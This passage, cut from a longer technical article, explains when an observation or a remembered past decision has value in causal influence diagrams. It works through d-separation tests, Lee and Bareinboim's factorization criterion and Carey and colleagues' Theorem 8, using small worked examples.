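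To prove this, consider a path that starts at a hidden fork and tries to leave the system and the systems below it:

- It could go up into the parent system through X. The agent observes X, and X is not a collider on this path because of step 3, so X blocks it.
- It could go through D or through the decision of a system below. Sufficient recall places all of those decisions after D, and a path through them can't carry information back to what the agent saw before acting at D.
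- It could leave the tree by another arrow. After pruning, the only such arrows are information links. Sufficient recall ensures that, among the nodes below X on these paths, the agent can see only the collider observations at D or earlier. We are already conditioning on those, so they block the path.

The remaining case is the collider observations from the systems below, which can depend on Q. For example, if the agent has to pass Q along at a later decision, a collider in that decision's system picks out a bit from a string, at a position that depends on Q. But the string is random and hidden, so the agent sees a 0 or a 1 without knowing its position, and 0 and 1 are equally likely whatever Q is.

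Van Merwijk and colleagues make this precise by counting. They fix x and all the collider observations, then choose any bit of Q other than bit x. Of the settings of the hidden strings consistent with these fixed values, exactly as many have the chosen bit equal to 0 as equal to 1. All settings are equally likely, so the agent can do no better than guess the bit.

### Working back from the last decision

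Suppose the tree has k systems. Each contributes at most 1 to the total utility, so no policy can achieve more than k. If the agent performs its task in every system, each message reaches the right utility node and the total utility is exactly k. An optimal policy must therefore obtain a utility of 1 from every system with certainty.

The argument starts with systems that have no children, where the only nodes between D and U are chance nodes that copy what they receive. To be certain of the reward, the agent must name a bit that it knows, and it knows only bit number x, so it must report x. If the info path has no colliders, the utility compares the agent's answer with x directly, and the agent must again report x.

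We next consider a system whose children we have already dealt with. In each child system, the agent reports the value that reaches it, so it passes messages along the parent's paths just as a chance node would. The parent system's utility node then computes the right comparison, and the same argument shows that the agent must report x in this system too. We repeat this step up to the root. Sufficient recall makes this order possible because it puts every child system's decision after its parent's.

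In the root system, the agent must report the value of X at D with certainty to get an expected utility of k. It can't do this without the link X → D. X is a fair bit, every decision before D has only one available action, and the collider observations are equally likely whether X is 0 or 1, so X remains equally likely to be 0 or 1 given everything else the agent sees. The best expected utility without the link is therefore below k, and X has positive value for D.

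Van Merwijk and colleagues state this step slightly too strongly in their appendix. They write that the agent is certain to earn nothing in a system where it departs from its task, and that a departure always loses more than it gains elsewhere. Neither is true in the two-decision example. When V and X differ, the agent does better at D′ by naming X and guessing the bit, which earns 1.5 on average instead of 1. So, depending on what the agent did earlier, performing the later task may not be best. The theorem needs only the weaker, correct statement that a policy can't earn the full k unless the agent performs every task with certainty.

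We now have a model on the normal-form graph in which the root's X has positive value for D. Every change that produced this graph was a homomorphism, so we can transfer the model back to the original graph, where X still has positive value for D.

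## The value of remembering one's own earlier decisions

Theorem 7 covers links from chance nodes to decisions. A link D → D′ between decisions means that the agent remembers at D′ what it did at D. For these links, repeated removal is still sound but no longer complete, because the agent can fix its own action in advance, unlike the outcome of a coin flip. It chooses the rules for D and D′ together, so if its rule at D is always to choose 1, it can choose a rule for D′ that assumes D = 1.

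### A worthless memory

The simplest example comes from van Merwijk and colleagues. It has three arrows, D → D′, D → U and D′ → U, and the agent observes nothing at D. To test the link D → D′, we condition only on D′, since the agent observes nothing besides D at D′. The arrow D → U is still an open path, so D is requisite and repeated removal keeps the link.

Let D be a decision, and let U be 1 if the two actions match and 0 otherwise. If D were a fair coin instead, this would be the coin game, where the link is worth 0.5.

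| Rule at D | Best expected utility with memory of D | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 or 1 with equal probability | 1 | 0.5 |

The memory helps only if the agent randomises at D, which it has no reason to do. The test keeps the link because d-separation guarantees independence under every policy, including random ones. Shachter distinguishes several meanings of dependence in diagrams with decisions, one of which assumes that the agent makes every decision optimally. In that sense, U need not depend on D here, because D need not vary.

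The memory is also worthless in every other model on this graph, because some deterministic policy is always optimal, as Lee and Bareinboim prove. In this graph, a deterministic rule at D is a fixed action, so the agent can choose its best response to that action without remembering it.

The graph has perfect recall, so forgetting doesn't explain the test's mistake. The argument depends on there being only one agent. In Milch and Koller's example, a film star wants to visit the same restaurant twice without a robot predicting which one. Because he faces an opponent, he has a reason to pick the first night's restaurant at random, and remembering his choice would be valuable because he could then return to it.

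### Implied decisions

Most decisions have observations, so even a deterministic rule can produce different actions. But someone who knows the rule and the observations can work out the action. Lee and Bareinboim build this into d-separation by enlarging the set of known variables. For a set of nodes S, they compute a closure, written ⌈S⌉:

1. Start with the nodes in S.
2. Add every decision whose observations are all in the set already.
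3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing left to add.

The decisions this procedure adds are implied decisions. A decision without observations belongs to every closure, even that of the empty set, so the agent in the first example always knows D.

We can now state a simple rule for remembered decisions. If

$$D \in \lceil \mathrm{Pa}(D') \setminus \{D\} \rceil,$$

then D has no value for D′ in any model. To prove this, take an optimal deterministic policy. At D′, the agent can work out the implied decisions one by one, in the order in which the procedure added them, until it reaches D. It then applies its original rule at D′ to the result. This gives the same action as before without using the link. The proof doesn't assume sufficient recall.

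By the third month, the farmer who keeps records of his pig has three test results and knows whether he injected the pig in each of the first two months. He based the first injection only on the first test result, so he can work it out from that result. He can then work out the second injection from the first two results and the first injection. He could throw away his injection records and still earn 729 kroner on average, as long as he kept the test results. That would leave 8 combinations to consider in the third month instead of 32, and each further month would double the number instead of quadrupling it. The plain graphical test doesn't rule out the injection records, because injections affect the pig's later health, which the farmer can't see.

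The same is true of any agent with perfect recall, because it remembers all its past chance observations, and these imply all its past decisions. Lee and Bareinboim have a more general result: an agent doesn't need to observe its earlier actions if it can instead observe what it based them on. Letting it observe this may require new links, so the result doesn't show that remembering an action is worthless to an agent that has forgotten what it based the action on.

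The closure can also show that a chance observation is worthless. In one of the paper's graphs, the agent sees X at both decisions. Its first action D affects both its utility U and a report R, and at D′ it sees R but not D. The path R ← D → U is open given D′ and X, so R is requisite. But X implies D, so the agent can work out D without R. If we condition on the closure of the agent's other observations, which includes D, the path is blocked and we can delete R → D′. This doesn't contradict Theorem 7, because the graph lacks sufficient recall.

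Deleting the link from an implied decision can make the best policy harder to find. Suppose the first example has the same payoffs as the two team members who couldn't communicate, so that the agent gets 2 if both actions are 1 and 1 if both are 0. With the link, backward induction shows that the agent should repeat D at D′, and therefore choose 1 at D. Without the link, the maximum is still 2, but the graph no longer has sufficient recall, and improving one rule at a time can get stuck with both actions at 0. The farmer can avoid this difficulty by solving the problem with full records and then rewriting his rules to use only the tests.

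### A valuable memory with sufficient recall

For the memory of D to have value, the agent needs a reason to let D vary with something that it won't know at D′. Consider a graph with these arrows:

- X → D and X → U₁
- D → U₁, D → U₂ and D → D′
- D′ → U₂

Let X be a fair bit that the agent sees only at D. U₁ is 1 if D equals X and 0 otherwise. U₂ is 1 if D′ equals D and 0 otherwise.

If the agent remembers D, it can copy X at D and repeat that action at D′, which earns 2. If it doesn't remember D, it observes nothing at D′, so some best policy always takes the same action there, say 1. When X is 1, the agent chooses 1 at D and earns 2. When X is 0, its action at D can match either X or D′ but not both, so it earns 1. The average is 1.5, so remembering D is worth 0.5.

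To check that this graph has sufficient recall, put D before D′. The only utility downstream of D′ is U₂, and the agent observes D there, so we need

$$\Pi_D \perp U_2 \mid \{D, D'\},$$

where Π<sub>D</sub> is the policy node of D. Every path from Π<sub>D</sub> starts with Π<sub>D</sub> → D. If it continues forwards to U₁, U₂ or D′, then D blocks it. If it turns back to X, then D is an open collider, but the only way on from X is to U₁. There the path meets another collider, which is closed because U₁ is not in the conditioning set and has no descendants. So no open path reaches U₂. In practical terms, repeating D is the best rule at D′ whatever rule the agent used at D.

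The graph doesn't have perfect recall, because the agent has forgotten X by the time it reaches D′. If we add the link X → D′, the agent can infer D from X, so remembering D becomes worthless.

### Decisions as messages

If we combine U₁ and U₂ into a single utility node U, with arrows from X, D and D′, the previous model still fits as long as U is the sum of the two payments. Remembering D can therefore still be worth 0.5. But the graph no longer has sufficient recall, because U is downstream of D′ and the path Π<sub>D</sub> → D ← X → U is open given D and D′.

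Carey and colleagues use this combined graph to show how the choice of info path matters when the observation is itself a decision. Two obvious info paths from D to U are D → U and D ← X → U. If we choose the first and reward the agent only for making D′ match D, remembering D has no value, because the agent can fix both actions in advance. If we choose the second and reward it for making D′ match X, remembering D has a value of 0.5, because the agent can't know X at D′ unless its earlier action reveals it. Their method therefore starts the info path from a remembered decision by going back to a chance node that the decision observed.

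In the second model, U doesn't depend directly on D, so we can delete the arrow D → U. This leaves X → D → D′ → U and X → U, which is the simplest example that Carey and colleagues give of a valuable past decision. It is the same as the earlier problem, where adding either link alone was useless but adding both was worth 0.5. The agent's first action is useful only because it carries information about X to the agent's second decision.

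| Rule at D | Expected utility if D′ repeats D | Expected utility if D′ reverses D |
|---|---|---|
| Copy X | 1 | 0 |
| Reverse X | 0 | 1 |
| Always 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Either of two codes works as long as the agent uses the same one at both decisions, so the best rule at D′ depends on the rule at D. The best rule at D also depends on the rule at D′, because D affects U only through D′ and the agent doesn't observe D′ when it chooses D. Neither ordering of the decisions therefore gives the graph sufficient recall.

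The number of available actions limits how much information the message can carry. If X took four equally likely values and D still had only two actions, the agent could do no better than 0.5 with the memory and 0.25 without it.

### What is proved about past decisions

Repeated removal is sound for past decisions because the earlier proof fixes the rule at D, which turns D into a chance node.

We can strengthen repeated removal by also deleting links from implied decisions, and sometimes one kind of deletion makes the other possible. Suppose we add to the first example a variable X whose only arrow is the observation X → D. The agent can't see X at D′, so X doesn't imply anything useful there. But X is nonrequisite for D, so we can delete X → D. D then has no observations, which makes it an implied decision, so we can delete D → D′ too.

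With this extra rule, however, the order of deletions can affect the result. Suppose the agent in the earlier graph with U₁ and U₂ sees both X and D at D′. X is nonrequisite for D′, because the agent only needs to repeat D. D is an implied decision, because the agent can work it out from X. So in every model, deleting either link alone leaves the agent's best expected utility unchanged, but deleting both can lower it from 2 to 1.5. We therefore have to delete one link and then test again, and the final graph depends on which link we chose. The intersection property, which prevents this when we use repeated removal alone, can fail once we allow for deterministic rules.

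The proof of Theorem 7 doesn't apply to past decisions, because it makes the root observation X a fair random bit, and we can't assign a distribution to a decision. van Merwijk and colleagues left the value of remembering past decisions for future work. So even for graphs with sufficient recall, there is no proof that a link from a past decision has value in some model whenever the known rules don't delete it.

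In 2024, Carey and colleagues reported that nobody had proved any criterion complete for past decisions, but they proved that memory can have value in a class of graphs that includes the message example. Lee and Bareinboim's general condition can be used to show that some memories are worthless, but it may not cover every worthless memory. In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) again present that condition as sufficient for dropping observations, but do not prove that it covers every observation an optimal agent could drop. A complete criterion for past decisions does not seem to have appeared since 2024.

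## Ruling out value when recall is imperfect

Two simple tests still work without sufficient recall. If no directed path leads from D to a utility node, nothing the agent observes at D has value. And a nonrequisite observation has no value for D, because the earlier proof of this never assumes that the agent remembers anything. (When Carey and colleagues list these tests for the general case, they leave D out of the conditioning set of the second one, although they include it when discussing a single decision. Without D, the test would keep the worthless coin in X → D → U.)

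Both tests can keep worthless observations, because they examine one decision at a time and allow for any rules at the others. Suppose two friends want to meet but can't contact each other. We can treat them as one agent with decisions D₁ and D₂. Each friend sees the weather W and an app's reading R of the weather, which is right 80% of the time. Meeting in the park is worth 2 if it's dry and nothing if it's wet, meeting in a café is worth 1, and failing to meet is worth nothing. The arrows are:

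- W → R and W → U
- W → D₁, W → D₂, R → D₁ and R → D₂
- D₁ → U and D₂ → U

The app's reading is requisite for D₁ because the path R → D₂ → U is open. If the second friend chooses where to go based on the reading, the first needs to know it too. But both can see the weather itself, so they lose nothing by agreeing to ignore the app. To prove this from the graph, we have to change both friends' rules at once.

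Lee and Bareinboim's 2020 criterion can show that an observation has no value when recall is imperfect. Their Lemma 1 gives conditions under which expected utility splits into convenient factors. We then use Theorem 2 to check whether the agent can replace the observations we want to drop with values chosen in advance.

### The three conditions

To use the criterion, we first choose four sets of variables:

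- **D**, the decisions whose rules we will change
- **K**, the observations that these decisions keep
- **Z**, the observations we want to drop, plus any other variables that we need to fix along the way
- **H**, hidden variables that influence **Z**, which can be empty

We also choose an order for the variables in **D**, **K** and **Z**. The subscript ≺V restricts a set to its members that come before V in this order. As before, Π stands for policy nodes, and ⌈S⌉ is the set S together with the decisions it implies. U is the only utility node. Carey and colleagues call the sets LB-factorizable, after Lee and Bareinboim's initials, if some order satisfies three conditions.

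**Condition I.** The chosen actions and kept observations separate utility from the rules that produced the actions:

$$U \perp \Pi_{\mathbf D} \mid \lceil \mathbf D \cup \mathbf K \rceil.$$

**Condition II.** For every kept observation X,

$$X \perp \Pi_{\mathbf D_{\prec X}} \cup \mathbf Z_{\prec X} \cup \mathbf H \mid \lceil (\mathbf D \cup \mathbf K)_{\prec X} \rceil.$$

So given the earlier actions and kept observations, X is independent of the earlier rules, the earlier members of **Z** and the hidden variables.

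**Condition III.** For every decision D in **D**, the variables before D in the order include all of D's observations and none of its descendants.

Any order in which causes come before their effects satisfies condition III. The difficulty is finding one order that satisfies both conditions II and III.

### The factorization

If the three conditions hold, the expected utility of an optimal deterministic policy is

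$$\mathbb E[U] = \sum_{\mathbf k,\mathbf d} G(\mathbf k,\mathbf d) \sum_{\mathbf h,\mathbf z} P(\mathbf h) \prod_{Z \in \mathbf Z} P(z \mid \mathbf v_{\prec Z}, \mathbf h) \prod_{D \in \mathbf D} \pi(d \mid \mathrm{pa}_D).$$

Here **v**<sub>≺Z</sub> is the values of everything before Z in the order, and pa<sub>D</sub> is the values of D's observations. G(**k**, **d**) is the probability that the kept observations equal **k** when the decisions in **D** are set to **d** by intervention, multiplied by the expected utility given **k** under that intervention.

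Importantly, G doesn't depend on **z**. The variables in **Z** appear in the formula only in their own probabilities and in the agent's rules. If the agent acts as if one of them had a different value, this changes its actions, but not how the actions and kept observations determine utility.

### The fix operation

We next ask whether each decision can do without the variables in **Z**. For each Z in **Z**, let V<sub>Z</sub> be the smallest set of earlier variables and hidden variables that Z's probability depends on in the formula above. Starting from a set T, the fix operation works as follows:

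1. Add every decision that the current set implies.
2. Add each Z for which the current set contains all of V<sub>Z</sub> except the hidden variables.
3. Repeat until there is nothing left to add.

The result, fix(T), contains everything that the agent can work out or replace with a value chosen in advance if it knows only T. Theorem 2 requires that, for every D in **D**,

$$\mathrm{fix}(\mathrm{Pa}(D) \setminus \mathbf Z) \supseteq \mathrm{Pa}(D).$$

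If so, we can delete all the links from **Z** to **D** together without lowering the best attainable expected utility in any model.

### Remembering a fixed action

A simple first test is the graph with arrows D → D′, D → U and D′ → U, where remembering D is worthless. Carey and colleagues show that the criterion gives the right answer here. To apply it, we choose **D** = {D′} and **Z** = {D}, leave **K** and **H** empty, and put D before D′.

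- Condition I requires U to be d-separated from the policy node of D′ given ⌈{D′}⌉, which is {D, D′}. The path through D′ → U is blocked at D′, and the path D′ ← D → U is blocked at D.
- Condition II holds because there are no kept observations.
- Condition III holds because D is the only observation at D′ and is not its descendant.

The factorization is then

$$\mathbb E[U] = \sum_{d'} G(d') \sum_d P(d)\, \pi(d' \mid d),$$

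where G(d′) is the expected utility if someone sets D′ to d′. This is correct only because D is deterministic. Suppose that U is 1 if the two actions match and 0 otherwise, and that the agent chooses D at random and copies it at D′. It always earns 1, but the formula gives 0.5, because an action set by hand at D′ matches a random D only half the time. If D is always 1 and D′ copies it, the formula correctly gives 1.

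In the last step, dropping D leaves D′ with no observations, so we compute fix(∅). The empty set implies D, and D implies D′, so fix(∅) = {D, D′}. This set contains D, so we can delete the link from D to D′.

In the message graph, with arrows X → D → D′ → U and X → U, the same choice of sets violates condition I. D now observes X, so ⌈{D′}⌉ contains only D′, and the path D′ ← D ← X → U is open. The condition should fail here because remembering D can be worth 0.5.

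### Two decisions that share observations

The graph of the two friends follows one of Lee and Bareinboim's harder examples, in which two decisions share two observations and one observation can be fixed given the other. We choose **D** = {D₁, D₂}, **K** = {W} and **Z** = {R}. There are no hidden variables, and we use the order W, R, D₁, D₂.

Condition I holds because we condition on D₁, D₂ and W, and every path from either policy node to U passes through one of these at a point where conditioning on it blocks the path. Condition II holds because nothing comes before W. Condition III holds because both friends' observations come first. If we had put R before W, condition II would have failed, since the app's reading gives information about the weather.

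The factorization is

$$\mathbb E[U] = \sum_{w,d_1,d_2} P(w)\,\mathbb E[U \mid w,d_1,d_2] \sum_r P(r \mid w)\,\pi_1(d_1 \mid w,r)\,\pi_2(d_2 \mid w,r).$$

If we rearrange the sums, this becomes an average over readings for each kind of weather. Let m(w, r) be the friends' expected utility when the weather is w and the reading is r. Then

$$\mathbb E[U] = \sum_w P(w) \sum_r P(r \mid w)\, m(w,r) \leq \sum_w P(w) \max_r m(w,r).$$

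Let r\*(w) be a reading that achieves the maximum for weather w. The friends can agree on this function in advance. Each then looks at the weather, works out r\*(w), and acts as if the app had shown it.

Suppose it's dry half the time, and the friends' first rule is to go to the park if the app says dry and to the café if it says wet. This isn't their best policy, so we can see what fixing the reading does.

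| Weather | App | Probability | Utility if they follow the app | Reading they pretend to see | Utility if they pretend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Dry | 0.4 | 2 | Dry | 2 |
| Dry | Wet | 0.1 | 1 | Dry | 2 |
| Wet | Dry | 0.1 | 0 | Wet | 1 |
| Wet | Wet | 0.4 | 1 | Wet | 1 |
| Average | | | 1.3 | | 1.5 |

Pretending raises their expected utility from 1.3 to 1.5. If they had started with an optimal policy, pretending would have changed nothing.

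We can reach the same conclusion with the fix operation, without the numbers. The probability of R depends only on W, so V<sub>R</sub> = {W}. Each friend keeps W. We can add R to {W}, and then both decisions, since W and R imply them. The resulting set contains everything each friend observes, so we can delete both links from R.

This works only because both friends see the weather. Suppose the second friend sees just the app. Conditions I to III still hold with the same sets, but this friend keeps no observations, and fix(∅) is empty because we can't choose a reading without knowing the weather. The criterion therefore doesn't let us delete the links. The reading has value for the second friend in this model, because both friends can follow the app and earn 1.3, whereas they can earn only 1 if the second friend has no reading and must go to the same place every day.

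This case also exposes a mistake in Carey and colleagues' reprint of Theorem 2. They define V<sub>Z</sub> as a smallest set that makes Z independent of the hidden variables. There are no hidden variables here, so V<sub>R</sub> would be empty, and the theorem would wrongly imply that the friends could drop the reading, when doing so loses 0.3. The 2020 definition of V<sub>Z</sub> avoids this mistake.

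Lee and Bareinboim also give an example in which the shared observation is unrelated to everything else, like a coin that both friends see, so the agent can fix it at one value. In another of their graphs, the agent observes an earlier action and a variable it influences at both of two decisions. The agent can keep that variable and fix the action given it, so the order in which we fix variables need not follow the arrows.

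### Fixing one variable after another

Sometimes we can fix a variable only after we have fixed others. This happens in a graph, again based on one of Lee and Bareinboim's, with these arrows:

- A → D and A → B
- D → B and D → U
- X → B, X → D′ and X → U
- B → D′
- D′ → U

The agent sees A at its first decision, D, and sees X and B at its second, D′. All three observations are requisite. A is requisite for D because of the path A → B → D′ → U, and B is requisite for D′ because of the path B ← D → U. Implied decisions don't help by themselves either, because the agent can't work out D at D′ without knowing A.

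We choose **D** = {D, D′}, **K** = {X} and **Z** = {A, B}, with the order A, X, D, B, D′. Condition I holds because D, D′ and X block every path from the policy nodes to U. Condition II requires X to be independent of A, which comes before it. It is, since every path between them contains a collider that we haven't conditioned on. Condition III holds because each decision comes after its observations and before its descendants. The factorization is

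$$\mathbb E[U] = \sum_a P(a) \sum_{x,d,d'} P(x)\,\mathbb E[U \mid x,d,d']\,\pi(d \mid a) \sum_b P(b \mid a,x,d)\,\pi(d' \mid x,b).$$

So V<sub>A</sub> is empty and V<sub>B</sub> = {A, X, D}. We run the fix operation once for each decision.

| Step | For D, which keeps nothing | For D′, which keeps X |
|---|---|---|
| Start | ∅ | X |
| Fix A at one value | A | X, A |
| Add D, which A implies | A, D | X, A, D |
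| Fix B given A, X and D | Not possible without X | X, A, D, B |
| Observations we need to recover | A | X, B |

Both decisions recover everything they observed, so D needs no observations and D′ needs only X. (The operation also adds D′ at the end of the last column, which makes no difference.)

For a model on this graph, let A and X be fair bits, let B copy D, and let U be 1 if D′ = D ⊕ X. The agent can copy A at D and choose B ⊕ X at D′, which always earns 1. If we fix A at 0, the agent always chooses 0 at D. B is then always 0, so the agent can ignore it and copy X at D′, which also always earns 1. The agent needed B only because its first action depended on A, and that dependence did not increase its utility.

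Lee and Bareinboim's largest example has four decisions, six observations and ten information links. Hidden variables influence some of the observations, and the agent can fix these too, because it only has to choose imagined values for them in advance. The criterion reduces the ten links to four. Two decisions keep only the observation C₁, and the other two keep only C₄.

Lee and Bareinboim argue that no more links can be removed without lowering the best expected utility, but their model doesn't prove this. In it, C₁ and C₄ each contain two random bits, and the agent gets utility 1 if the exclusive-or of its four actions equals the exclusive-or of these four bits. One decision could therefore report the exclusive-or of both bits in C₁, and the other decision that sees C₁ could ignore it. We can repair the argument by giving each decision its own bit to match and setting the utility to 1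 only if all four match. Removing any one of the links then lowers the best expected utility from 1 to 0.5.

### Why dropping the observations is harmless

The general proof follows the same steps as the example of the friends and the app. In any model, we can start from a deterministic optimal policy. The factorization averages over the hidden variables, so some setting of them gives at least the average, and we fix them at that setting. Next, we take the first variable Z in **Z**. For each setting of V<sub>Z</sub>, the expression averages over the values of Z, so fixing Z at its best value for that setting can't lower the total. We then do the same for each remaining variable in turn.

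After this, the agent's rules depend on the kept observations and a set of imagined values. The fix operation guarantees that, at each decision, the agent can compute the imagined values it needs from the observations kept for that decision. The agent uses the same functions at every decision, so its actions stay coordinated. The remaining formula is exactly the expected utility of a policy that ignores the dropped observations.

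This policy does at least as well as the optimal one we started with. It can't do better, because the agent could already have followed it with all the links in place. The two maxima are therefore equal, and since the argument uses only the graph, they are equal in every model with that graph.

### Minimality under optimality

Bareinboim and colleagues restate the result in their 2026 introduction to causal reinforcement learning. They call a choice of decisions and observations a policy space. A policy space is minimal under optimality if, in at least one model, every smaller policy space has a lower maximum expected utility. The 2020 paper called this property non-redundancy under optimality.

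The criterion is presented as a sufficient condition for a policy space *not* to be minimal, and the exact conditions are left to the 2020 paper. The fix operation is also described as marking nodes in a second graph, where each variable's parents are the variables that its probability or decision rule depends on. The operation marks the kept observations first, then any node whose parents are all marked.

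The criterion proves more than non-minimality. Non-minimality requires each model to have a smaller policy space that does equally well, but that space can differ between models. Theorem 2 gives a single smaller policy space that does equally well in every model.

The converse would be that a policy space is minimal whenever the criterion allows nothing to be dropped. Bareinboim and colleagues restate the criterion but neither prove the converse nor report progress on it. Carey and colleagues had taken a step towards it in 2024 by proving that condition I is necessary for ruling out value in a wide class of graphs, but they left open whether the whole criterion is complete.

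Smaller policy spaces can help an agent that has to learn by trial and error. In the 2020 paper's main example, an agent can control up to two variables and choose what to observe for each, which gives 15 policy spaces. Only seven are minimal under optimality. In a simulation, an agent that tried all 15 learned very slowly for about the first 2,000 rounds, while one that tried only the seven found the best policy sooner.

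To find the smaller policy spaces with this criterion, we have to choose the four sets and the order, and if one choice fails, another may succeed. Lee and Bareinboim suggest checking every policy space in turn. Arsenyan, Grosnit and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Causal Bayesian Optimisation*, use a search of this kind to find the policy spaces that could be best, and report that the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of variables.

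## Proving value possible when recall is imperfect

If Lee and Bareinboim's criterion doesn't let us drop an observation, the observation may have value in some model, or the criterion may be too weak to show that it has none. Carey and colleagues took a large class of graphs, including many without sufficient recall, and showed how to build, for every link in them, a model in which the observation has value.

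### Theorem 8

The theorem is for graphs with one utility node U. For an observation X, let **O**<sub>X</sub> contain every decision in the graph except X, and everything that those decisions observe except X. (If X is itself a decision, then a chance node that the agent saw at X is in **O**<sub>X</sub> only if some other decision observes it too.) As before, Π<sub>D</sub> is the policy node of D, and ⌈S⌉ is the set S together with the decisions it implies. The theorem makes three assumptions about every decision D and every observation X at D:

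- **A.** There is a directed path from D to U.
- **B.** $X \not\perp U \mid \{D\} \cup \mathrm{Pa}(D) \setminus \{X\}$.
- **C.** $\Pi_D \not\perp U \mid \lceil \mathbf{O}_X \rceil$.

If all three hold throughout the graph, then for every link X → D there is a model in which X has positive value of information for D.

Every decision can affect utility (A), and every observation is requisite (B). If either condition fails for a link, the simple tests already show that the observation is worthless.

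C is less obvious. **O**<sub>X</sub> contains D and all of D's observations except X. An open path from Π<sub>D</sub> therefore can't continue forwards through D or turn back through any other observation, so it has to start Π<sub>D</sub> → D ← X and go on from X to U. C means that X is not an implied decision and that it still carries information about utility when we know everything else the agent does or sees at *any* decision. B conditions only on what the agent does and sees at D.

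C is the opposite of the first condition in Lee and Bareinboim's criterion when we try to drop only X and let the rules at all other decisions change. In their overview, Carey and colleagues write that a graph where this condition always fails is "incompatible with materiality", but their theorem and proof show that it is compatible. The result is also Theorem 10 in Carey's thesis.

The message graph, with arrows X → D → D′ → U and X → U, satisfies all three assumptions, so by the theorem, remembering D can have value. Remembering D is worthless in the graph with arrows D → D′, D → U and D′ → U, which violates C because D has no observations and is therefore in ⌈{D′}⌉.

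The assumptions must hold for every link in the graph, even if we only want to test one. Other decisions may lie between D and U, and the agent needs a reason to pass information along at each of them, as it did in the proof for sufficient recall. It has one only if its observations at those decisions are informative too.

So one link that violates C can put a whole graph outside the theorem. In the example of the two friends who both see the weather and an app's reading of it, the reading violates C because the weather and the two decisions d-separate it from utility. Theorem 8 then gives no result for the weather either, although seeing the weather can matter. If the app is stuck on "dry" and it is dry half the time, the friends earn 1.5 on average when both can see the weather, but only 1 when one of them can't.

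### A messenger who can work out the answer

Without sufficient recall, an earlier decision can work out the answer and pass it on, which makes the observation we are testing unnecessary. Carey and colleagues illustrate this with a graph that has two decisions and these arrows:

- X → W and F → W
- X → D₁ and W → D₁
- X → D₂ and D₁ → D₂
- D₂ → U and F → U

We can think of the decisions as two members of a team. The first, a messenger, sees X and W and sends D₁ to the second, who sees X and D₁ and chooses D₂. Neither sees F, which affects utility. We want a model in which X has value for D₂.

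The graph lacks sufficient recall. If we put D₂ last, the path from the messenger's policy node through D₁ ← W ← F → U is open, because the second member observes D₁. If we put D₁ last, the rule at D₂ affects utility directly.

The graph satisfies A, B and C. For the link X → D₂, for example, **O**<sub>X</sub> contains D₁, D₂ and W. The path D₂ ← X → W ← F → U is open given this set because the set contains the path's only collider, W, but not X or F.

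Suppose we use the exclusive-or model from the single-decision proof. X and F are fair bits, W = X ⊕ F, and U is 1 if D₂ = F and 0 otherwise. The messenger is meant to pass on W, and the second member is meant to calculate X ⊕ W, which equals F. But the messenger also sees X, so they can calculate F themselves and send it. The second member then only has to repeat the message, so the team earns 1 whether or not the second member sees X, and X has zero value for D₂ in this model.

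### Narrowing the message

To give X value, we need an answer that is too long for the messenger to send. Let F consist of two independent fair bits, F[0] and F[1], and let W show only bit number X, so W = F[X]. The messenger can send one bit. The second member names a position i and a bit j, and

$$U = \mathbf{1}\{\,j = F[i]\,\}.$$

If the second member sees X, the messenger can send W and the second member can answer (X, D₁). This answer is always right, so the team earns 1.

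If the second member doesn't see X, their answer depends only on the message, so they prepare one answer for each of the two messages. By symmetry, this leaves three cases to consider.

| The two prepared answers | The messenger's best rule | Best expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| The same position with different bits, e.g. "F[0] is 0" and "F[0] is 1" | Send the right bit if X is that position, otherwise guess | 0.75 |
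| Different positions, e.g. "F[0] is 0" and "F[1] is 0" | Send the answer about position X if it is true, otherwise the other answer | 0.75 |
| Identical answers | Any | 0.5 |

In the first case, the messenger knows the relevant bit half the time and guesses the other half, which gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. In the second, the prepared answer about position X is true half the time. When it is false, the messenger switches to the answer about the bit they haven't seen, which is right half the time. This also gives 0.75. Without X at D₂, the team can therefore get at most 0.75, so the value of X for D₂ is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25.

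Both changes to the first model are necessary. If the messenger could send two bits, they could send X and F[X] together, and the second member would no longer need to see X. If F were still a single bit, a one-bit message could reveal it.

The idea of asking for a bit and its position comes from the proof for sufficient recall, where the agent received a separate reward for naming position X. Here U has no arrow from X, so it can't directly reward naming X. The second member has to name X because F[X] is the only hidden bit that anyone on the team knows.

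The loss is larger with longer strings. Let X be a number made of k fair bits and let F have 2ᵏ bits, one for each value of X. The messenger can still send only one bit. By the same reasoning, the best expected utility without X at D₂ is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2^{k+1}}.$$

This is 0.75 for k = 1, 0.625 for k = 2 and about 0.5005 for k = 10. The value of X for D₂ approaches 0.5 as k grows, because the messenger becomes less likely to know a bit that the second member has prepared to name.

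### Choosing the paths

To extend this example to any graph that satisfies A, B and C, Carey and colleagues first choose a set of paths for the link being tested, X → D.

**The control path** runs from X through D to U if X is a chance node. If X is a decision, the path starts one step earlier, at a chance node N that the agent observed at X.

C guarantees that such a node exists. If **O**<sub>X</sub> and the decisions it implies included everything the agent saw at X, they would imply X too, and X would then block every path that could satisfy C. So the agent saw something at X outside this set. It must be a chance node, because the set includes every decision other than X.

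For each decision that the control path enters through an observation, an **info path** runs from that observation to U. Carey's thesis requires this path to be open given everything else the agent does or sees, and the decisions that this implies. If the observation is itself a decision, the path must first go back to a chance node, as in the message graph. We can find this path by applying C to the link from N to X and adding the step X ← N at the start.

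C also ensures that no decision other than an info path's own starting point observes one of the path's chains or forks, since that node would then be in the conditioning set and would block the path. No other decision can be a collider on the path either, because the agent would observe both of the collider's neighbours on the path, and at least one of them would block the path.

**An auxiliary path** runs forwards to U from each collider on an info path. Because the info path is open, each collider leads to some decision, and by A that decision leads to U. With sufficient recall, the agent would see every collider's signal at D, but without it, the agent may see a signal only at another decision and have to pass it on. In the messenger example, the auxiliary path is W → D₁ → D₂ → U.

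The proof for sufficient recall used a tree of systems, because decisions on an info path needed their own systems. Here only the decisions on the control path need info paths, so the proof has to choose only finitely many of them, even though no order of the decisions gives sufficient recall. The decisions on auxiliary paths don't need separate rewards, because the agent can be sure of the main reward only if it passes on the right bits.

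### The model

The model assigns values along these paths. Let x be the value the control path carries, and let F₁, …, F<sub>J</sub> be the forks on an info path, in order.

| Part of the graph | What the model does there |
|---|---|
| Start of the control path | Produces k fair bits |
| Rest of the control path | Copies these bits towards U |
| First fork, F₁ | A string of fair bits, one for each value of x |
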